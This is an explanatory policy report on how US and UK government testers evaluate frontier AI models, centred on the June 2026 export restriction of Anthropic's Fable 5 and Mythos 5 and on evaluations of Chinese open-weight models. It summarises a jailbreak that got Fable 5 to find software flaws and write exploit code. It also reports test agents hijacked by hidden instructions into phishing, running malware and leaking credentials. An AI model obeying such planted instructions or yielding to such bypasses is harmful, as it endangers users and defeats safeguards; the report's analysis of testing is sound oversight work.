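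Other departments are adapting to Clayton's group. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its AI cases and serve as its main contact with the group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its members come from the FBI and the department's National Security Division, among others. The task force could help prosecutors and intelligence officers avoid interfering with each other's work, for instance when both are watching the same group of hackers, but it also adds another committee that information has to pass through.

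### One official in three posts

Cairncross lost his job that month, and administration officials announced on 19 November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him. A person familiar with the change said Trump had wanted him out for lacking the credentials to do the job well, according to another *Wall Street Journal* report, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (Hindustan Times). Cairncross had clashed with colleagues and with technology executives over how to oversee leading models without burdensome rules.

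Clayton also became acting National Cyber Director, because Davies cannot serve until the Senate confirms her (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, 23 November). He now oversees the intelligence agencies, chairs the Force and runs the cyber director's office.

This may speed up decisions, because Clayton can decide alone what three officials would have had to negotiate. But it weakens a check in the June order, which requires the Director of the NSA to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding whether a model is covered. For now, Clayton is both the National Cyber Director and the official who oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

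Two days later the White House announced that its cyber policy and operations teams would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, which coordinate policy for the president. It also promised CISA more than 400 new staff, on top of more than 200 already added, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. CISA had lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025, according to a congressional hearing the week before. If that figure already accounts for the 200 added, the agency would still have almost 600 fewer employees than in January 2025 after the new hiring.

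### The centre's move towards the White House

The White House has drawn the centre in more gradually. A senior Commerce official told The Information that in April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre jointly with him. In October the same outlet reported the plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed both claims. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

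The two sources have different interests, and the Commerce official's account makes his department look generous, while the White House official's makes Commerce look like the obstacle. But they agree that control was shifting. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that staff at the centre, which still formally belonged to Commerce, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who wanted to protect people still working there.

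Critics fear that political appointees, or companies with friends among them, could now change or bury the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The AP report gives no example of anyone altering a finding. The halt to publication is better evidence of the danger, because officials can suppress findings by withholding a report, and outsiders then have no published version to check against what the testers found.

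Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since decision-makers are more likely to listen to testers who work near them, and the centre had little influence from a distance. According to Transformer, the centre played only a minor part in the summer's decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, even though it seems to have tested one of them days before the government acted.

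Both readings could turn out to be right. Advisers often gain influence in private by giving up the freedom to disagree in public. That might be a fair exchange for advice about a classified exploit, but it is a poor one for routine assessments, which are useful largely because people outside the government can read them. The benefits also depend on who is in the White House. Cairncross was leaving five weeks after the reported plan to have the three officials answer to him and Kratsios.

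### Money, staff and directors

Two common comparisons with the American centre's budget both imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year. The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios differ because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan to the centre from the Technology Modernization Fund, which adds $5 million a year for two years.

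The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre, and its budget per employee is also larger, though less than twice as large. The extra money could pay for better salaries or more computing power. The centre receives its loan money over two years, half each year, and the gap will widen again when that money runs out unless Congress replaces it.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. Fall took over and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

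Turnover of this kind particularly harms a unit that relies on voluntary agreements. Companies that disclose their weaknesses want to know who will see that information in future, and researchers with an offer from a laboratory want to know whether the unit will still exist. Burns' removal also makes recruitment harder, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for a company that builds them. According to Transformer, the centre nonetheless had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington that summer, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

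Even with a permanent director and a larger budget, the centre would still need a clear purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms to check their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit an outside firm's access or stop using it, and few such firms could judge a model's answer about a nuclear weapon. But government testers can do what private firms can't only if the government gives them the necessary classified information and authority.

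### The British arrangement

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the technology department, but it has many links to the security agencies and the centre of government. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, as Transformer first reported. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulators' work.

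These links help because some knowledge is hard to put in a memo. A director who has worked at GCHQ knows whom to call about a suspicious result and how to ask without revealing too much. Leung can explain a finding to the prime minister without waiting for it to pass through a department. The American plan to move three officials to the White House might have a similar effect, but the British institute has kept its own staff and continued to publish.

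The UK's response to Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows the arrangement at its best. Eight days after Anthropic announced the model, ministers were citing test results for the model to businesses. Official messages still differed, with Ofcom describing the model's advance in much milder terms than ministers did.

Transformer gives another reason to think that the British institute does well. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the US centre. The structure may not explain this difference, because the British have far more people and money, and companies choose which findings to credit. The centre may also have reported flaws privately, as it did in 2025 with flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI later made public.

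Close ties to GCHQ also have a drawback. An intelligence agency may want to use a flaw that the institute finds instead of having it fixed, so a foreign developer might reasonably ask where its test results go. There is no public evidence that the institute has passed on a flaw for that purpose, and it sent OpenAI a dozen or more reports in 2025, which suggests that it usually helps to fix what it finds.

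Good relations within government also cannot make up for a lack of power over companies. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, and neither the prime minister's adviser nor GCHQ could have forced the company to do so.

| | By subject: US, October 2024 to June 2026 | Security-led: US since June 2026 | Civilian institute with security ties: UK |
|---|---|---|---|
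| Contact for companies | The US centre | The centre for its own agreements; White House and security officials for the cyber test | AI Security Institute |
| Source of secret knowledge | NSA on cyber, Energy Department on nuclear | NSA and other intelligence and defence bodies | GCHQ, including the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Public results | The centre published assessments | Mostly halted | The institute publishes methods and many results |
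| Main strength | Each risk has a specialist | Testers are closer to people who can act | Findings reach ministers and the public quickly |
| Main failure | Nobody had to act on the centre's findings | Secrecy, rivalry and frequent changes of leader | No power to require access |

### Putting the centre into law

Two bills discussed in 2026 would have made the centre less dependent on presidents and commerce secretaries. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. The House Science Committee debated and amended the bill in the last week of June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

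The more ambitious Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. The centre would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one but could ignore its advice. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats found that provision too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

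Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats then take control, and members who have complained about the administration's secrecy will be able to set hearing agendas. To enact a new law, they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

Lawmakers also disagree about where the centre belongs. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with telling a successful company that its product is dangerous. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some members have considered the Energy, Defense or State Departments. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But moving the centre to Energy or Defense would put the government's main civilian testers inside a security department and make it harder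 to publish results or win the trust of researchers who don't want to work on weapons.

Establishing the centre by law would protect its existence and duties more than it would protect its staff. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office in 2021, but Trump still removed the director. CISA, also established by law, lost nearly 1,000 employees. Congress could also protect the centre's findings by requiring it to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with a written reason whenever officials withhold one.

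## How findings reach decisions on release, access and procurement

Neither American nor British law requires anyone to act on what government testers find in a model. The response depends on who learns of the finding and what powers they have. The developer can fix the fault and carry on, as OpenAI did within one business day after the US centre showed how to hijack ChatGPT Agent. It can also release the model in stages, so that defenders get it first. A government can restrict exports of the model or, as a customer, refuse to buy it. Between 9 June and 9 July 2026, the US government restricted one developer's models and delayed another's. Those two cases are the best public evidence of how much evaluations influence these decisions.

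### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and that none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

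Within days, researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and business partner, found a narrower way through. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Politico*'s account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, differs in that the administration had already asked Amazon for feedback.

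Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Security researchers began checking Amazon's claim independently, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026). On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood a minor bypass.

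The two sides disagree about how those calls went. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said Amodei refused to act and the administration then reluctantly restricted the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier warning that the government saw a threat. President Trump approved the restriction, although some in the White House worried it would hold back innovation.

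Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter would take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

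### What the finding was worth

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no advantage over using models already on the market.

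Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could check it because the rival models were publicly available. Outside specialists broadly agreed with the company. CyberScoop reports that some cybersecurity and AI experts sharply disagreed with the White House, because nobody had shown that the bypass gave access to the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. A group of experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

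The government worried that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might do the same and go further. Amazon's examples were trivial, but that doesn't fully answer the worry. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* also relays Semafor's claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the method. Solid evidence of this would justify haste far better than Amazon's report does, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company and that the company blocks access from inside China.

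House members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, about the decision at a hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the US centre, then called CAISI. But Transformer concluded that the centre's tests had little influence on the decision.

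These accounts are compatible. The centre may well have had a result that officials could cite. But government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the launch went ahead. The new information that week came from a company, through a phone call between two powerful men. The restriction followed a day later, which left officials little time for new testing.

### An export with nothing shipped

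Lutnick relied on two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, shows that Lutnick cited this risk and named China and Russia.

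Such an "is informed" letter can be issued quickly. It binds only the company that receives it, and Kessler told the House committee that it doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

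Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department's export-control powers covered remote use of Fable 5. A person who uses the model sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

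Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The department could argue that giving a foreigner access to a model is also a deemed export because of *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that it is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access a deemed export.

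Another difficulty is that the regulation on military intelligence covers a defined set of countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national, including, for example, a Canadian accountant. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

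Four House members from both parties had meanwhile asked for the evidence. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), dated 18 June, they asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether the department had judged all models by one standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, which matters because a developer can't easily satisfy a regulator that hasn't stated its criteria.

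### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. This is the clearest sign in the affair that evaluators changed an outcome, though it comes from one unnamed official who had a reason to present the process as technical.

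On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards but was open to anyone who signed up. Officials could accept weaker safeguards on Mythos 5 because they knew who its users were.

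For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour Amazon had found. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts might still have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. According to the company, the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also stops a larger number of harmless requests from programmers, which it passes to an older model.

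Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers cannot check this, because the centre's public reports were halted that month. The remark also seems to conflict with the official's claim that the centre had rejected the first fixes, but both could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one known trick.

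Lutnick lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. The department kept the right to reconsider if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian article based on a Reuters report. Beyond repairing one bypass, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for the government's own tests and research.

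The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score much higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Had the scale existed in June, officials and the company could still have disagreed about which score mattered more, but each would have known what worried the other.

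### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 series, whose most capable model is Sol, on the day Mythos 5 came back. OpenAI explains in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. The group had about 20 members, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved them one by one. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

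Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relays a report that the request followed concerns in the White House's National Cyber Director and science policy offices. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats before criminals and foreign governments could use the model. The public accounts don't mention a particular fault like the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

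CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The Commerce Department cleared the wider release, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. OpenAI announced the release date on 7 July and released the models two days later.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Already released | Before general release |
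| Trigger | Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Concerns in two White House offices |
| Instrument | Export licence requirement | Request |
| Access in the meantime | None at first; about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 organisations at first |
| Evaluators' part | CAISI and the NSA reportedly rejected the first fixes | CAISI ran additional tests |
| Duration | 18 days, 12 to 30 June | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July |

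OpenAI gave way to a request with no known legal order behind it, but two weeks earlier the government had forced its main rival's best models offline in an afternoon. Kessler connected the two events in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. The order's testing scheme is voluntary, but a developer that expects an export letter if it declines to take part may see the scheme as little different from a mandatory one.

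In both cases the evaluators seem to have had more influence over when a model returned than over whether to hold it back. Senior officials quickly decided to hold the models back, based on little public evidence. The evaluators then became useful because everyone needed a respectable technical reason to end the standoff. Their influence would not help if officials failed to react to a dangerous model.

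### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Testing a model may also reveal flaws in other people's software. If a model finds 50 flaws in a hospital database during a test, withholding the model does not fix them. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an *AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* to deal with such flaws. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to take part.

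The White House text gives the clearinghouse several jobs, which would follow each other roughly like this:

1. It coordinates the scanning, so that two organisations don't waste effort on the same program or mistake each other for attackers.
2. It collects or discovers possible flaws and checks that they are real.
3. It decides which ones need fixing first.
4. It coordinates the repairs with whoever maintains the software.
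5. It helps to distribute the patches to users.

A hypothetical example shows why the checking and ranking matter. Three companies each report 100 flaws in the same operating system. The same 40 flaws appear on all three lists, and the other 60 on each list are unique, so the 300 reports cover 220 different flaws. If a tenth of those are false alarms, 198 remain. A team that can repair 20 a week needs about ten weeks to fix them all, and an attacker could use the last flaw on the list throughout that time. Without a clearinghouse, the team would also have to sort through the 80 duplicates and 22 false alarms itself.

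Section 2(d) has no rule for flaws that an intelligence agency wants to keep for its own operations. The NSA helps shape the clearinghouse, so it may be among the first to learn of such flaws. The section also does not let officials order a software company to fix a flaw, and it does not require officials to publish how many flaws they receive or how long repairs take.

On 30 June, two days before the deadline, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse, which it said the order had established. The promise is evidence that a leading developer expected to use the clearinghouse, but not that the clearinghouse has begun to process flaws. It is still unclear whether it operates as the order describes.

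### Buying as a separate decision

A government can also use what it knows about a model to decide what to buy. It can choose another product without proving that the first one endangers the public. Test results can guide these choices, as in the US centre's work for the General Services Administration. The biggest dispute so far, however, had little to do with the model's abilities.

Just before the testing agreements of 5 May 2026, the Pentagon chose seven AI companies to supply its classified networks and left out Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" over its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

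The military has a serious argument against such limits. Commanders answer to elected leaders and the law, and they don't want a supplier's terms of service to decide what they may do during an operation. A supplier that can cut off a weapon during a dispute is a weakness, even if its intentions are good. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security follows the same reasoning and bars outside control of systems that US forces rely on.

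A developer knows how its model fails, and may reasonably refuse to let it choose targets without a person in control. It can also argue that a customer who dislikes the terms should buy elsewhere instead of labeling the company a danger to the country; the Pentagon had at least seven other suppliers. But a developer can't easily check how a customer uses its model on a classified network, so the written limits may matter more to it there than anywhere else.

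Anthropic sued, and a US judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The ruling had not ended the dispute by the beginning of July, when the article described the company as still pursuing its lawsuit.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, and in June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for organisations that run critical infrastructure. These decisions are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic's software could not be trusted, but they make sense if the label was a response to the company's contract terms.

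### When the customer is also the judge

The Defense Department buys AI models, and the NSA, which is part of the department, uses them and decides which ones exceed the classified cyber threshold. In June, the Commerce Department tested Fable 5, restricted it and then celebrated its return. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and so strengthen American leadership in AI, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

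Combining these roles can bias an official's judgement. An official who wants a model for an urgent project may dismiss a fault, while one who is angry with the supplier may exaggerate it. Nolan writes that the contract dispute had deepened hostility to Anthropic among the officials who deal with technology, but Sacks denied any link between the dispute and the June restriction.

The government's treatment of other companies gives some support to the suspicion that old grievances against Anthropic played a part. If Anthropic's tests were right, GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report, yet it stayed on the market. But the difference may also have innocent explanations. Anthropic had itself described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and some officials said the company would not work with government experts on the problem.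 The government also held back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so its caution extended beyond Anthropic. The public record doesn't show how much OpenAI's cooperation, rather than old grievances, explains why Anthropic received a letter and OpenAI a request.

An agency can also use its power over a release to get other things from a developer. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, had filed to sell shares to the public and needed its best models back online soon. The computing power and research staff it offered in June may be good for public safety, and the company says its commitments partly reflect work it was already doing. But an agency that gains resources when it lifts one restriction has a reason to impose another. Published criteria would limit this temptation, because outsiders could see whether the agency had asked for more than the fault required.

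### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

According to an NDTV Profit report, the accord is legally unenforceable, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Outsiders can check whether each signatory has met the end-of-December deadline for hiring its auditor. They will find it harder to judge the audit itself, because the company pays the auditor and a weak report may look much like a strong one.

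A company that breaks the accord breaks no law, but it made its promise to a president whose government buys AI and can restrict its export. This gives companies a reason to comply and lets officials be stricter with some signatories than with others.

### Findings without a power to stop a release

The British government has no comparable way to stop a release. When UK AISI finds a fault, it tells the developer, which decides whether to fix it. Some findings appear in the developer's *system card*, a document published with a model to describe its abilities, tests and known risks. Several appeared in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

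The government also passes on the institute's findings as advice, as in the ministers' letter to businesses about Mythos Preview in April. Ministers can send such a letter without first settling a dispute about export law.

Under this arrangement, a developer has less reason to fear sharing a weakness, because the institute can't use that information to take the product off the market. But the developer controls both the repair and the wording of the system card, and can exclude the institute altogether, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. British findings also have no independent authority in Washington. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model on 12 June along with everyone else.

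## Foreign models and the sharing of findings between governments

An American official worried by a test result can call the developer, hold up a contract or restrict exports by letter. None of this works well on DeepSeek or Z.ai, which are based in China and publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. The US centre tests Chinese models anyway, because American companies install them and attackers can use them. Its findings mainly help people who are deciding whether to install a model or may have to defend against attacks that use it.

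Foreign open-weight models have one advantage for testers, who can run them on their own computers for as long as they like without an agreement with the developer.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre, then called CAISI, to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

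The models differed more on security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked by instructions hidden in what they read than agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

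The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Such results depend heavily on the language used. In a later evaluation, published in December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed on average with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing the model only in English would therefore miss most of the problem.

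In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI expressed the gap as a single figure, about eight months. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and the centre converts the abilities into points. Every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months older.

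DeepSeek's own figures show V4 Pro performing as well as American models only two months older. Much of the difference between these figures and the centre's results comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its cyber score for V4 Pro is less reliable because the centre estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

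CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap with American models. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that a program had tailored to it.

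GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when testers asked it to build exploits step by step without stating such a purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and in more detail.

In these safeguard tests, the American models had their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only its refusal training. The tests fairly compare what users get, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters, but they are a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. The centre also did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed, so an attacker could get more help from the model than these results suggest.

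### Grading a rival

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". His department promotes American technology, so it had an interest in that result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the V4 Pro evaluation, said that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". It cited an index from the company Artificial Analysis that showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries, whereas the centre's chart showed the gap widening.

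Some of the centre's findings are hard to explain as propaganda. It reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. British testers also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 on their own set of short tasks. The two institutes work closely together, so this check is only partly independent, but the British had less reason to flatter American companies.

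Bias is easier to see in the wording and the choice of questions. The centre called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, although the score on one of its two cyber tests had risen from 36.7% to 50.5% while the other stayed at 40%. The centre also measured agreement with the Chinese government's claims but published no matching score for the US government's. The administration asked its testers to judge political speech in Chinese models after ending their role in judging it at home.

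The June 2026 halt on the centre's public reports strengthens this criticism. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, and an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed on 23 July. Both include scores for American models only for comparison.

### How AISI measures the lag

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

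The institute tests an open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between their releases. For the tests, it used 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and its simulated company network, The Last Ones.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
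| The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The result in the bottom right corner does not fit the headline finding, because V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. On this test, then, it trailed the frontier by more than seven months. The institute gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall through poor planning. The short tasks are also limited, because only eight of the 70 are at expert level. The institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, which probably makes the gap look slightly too wide.

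AISI tested only cyber abilities, so it limits the estimate to those and warns against drawing conclusions about others. The American results for V4 Pro show that a model can be nearly level in mathematics and far behind in programming, so a five-month lag in cyber is weak evidence about biology.

The estimate also describes the past, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open-weight developers find that jump hard to copy, the lag will grow.

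Price may matter to an attacker as much as the lag does. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### Once an equivalent model is public

Early access to an American model lets officials ask for a better filter, choose who gets the model first or press for a delay. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, none of these steps keeps that ability from attackers. In June 2026 a letter from Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide within hours. A letter could not do the same to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy. Restricting an American model at that stage could even leave defenders worse off,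 because they would lose a tool while attackers kept theirs.

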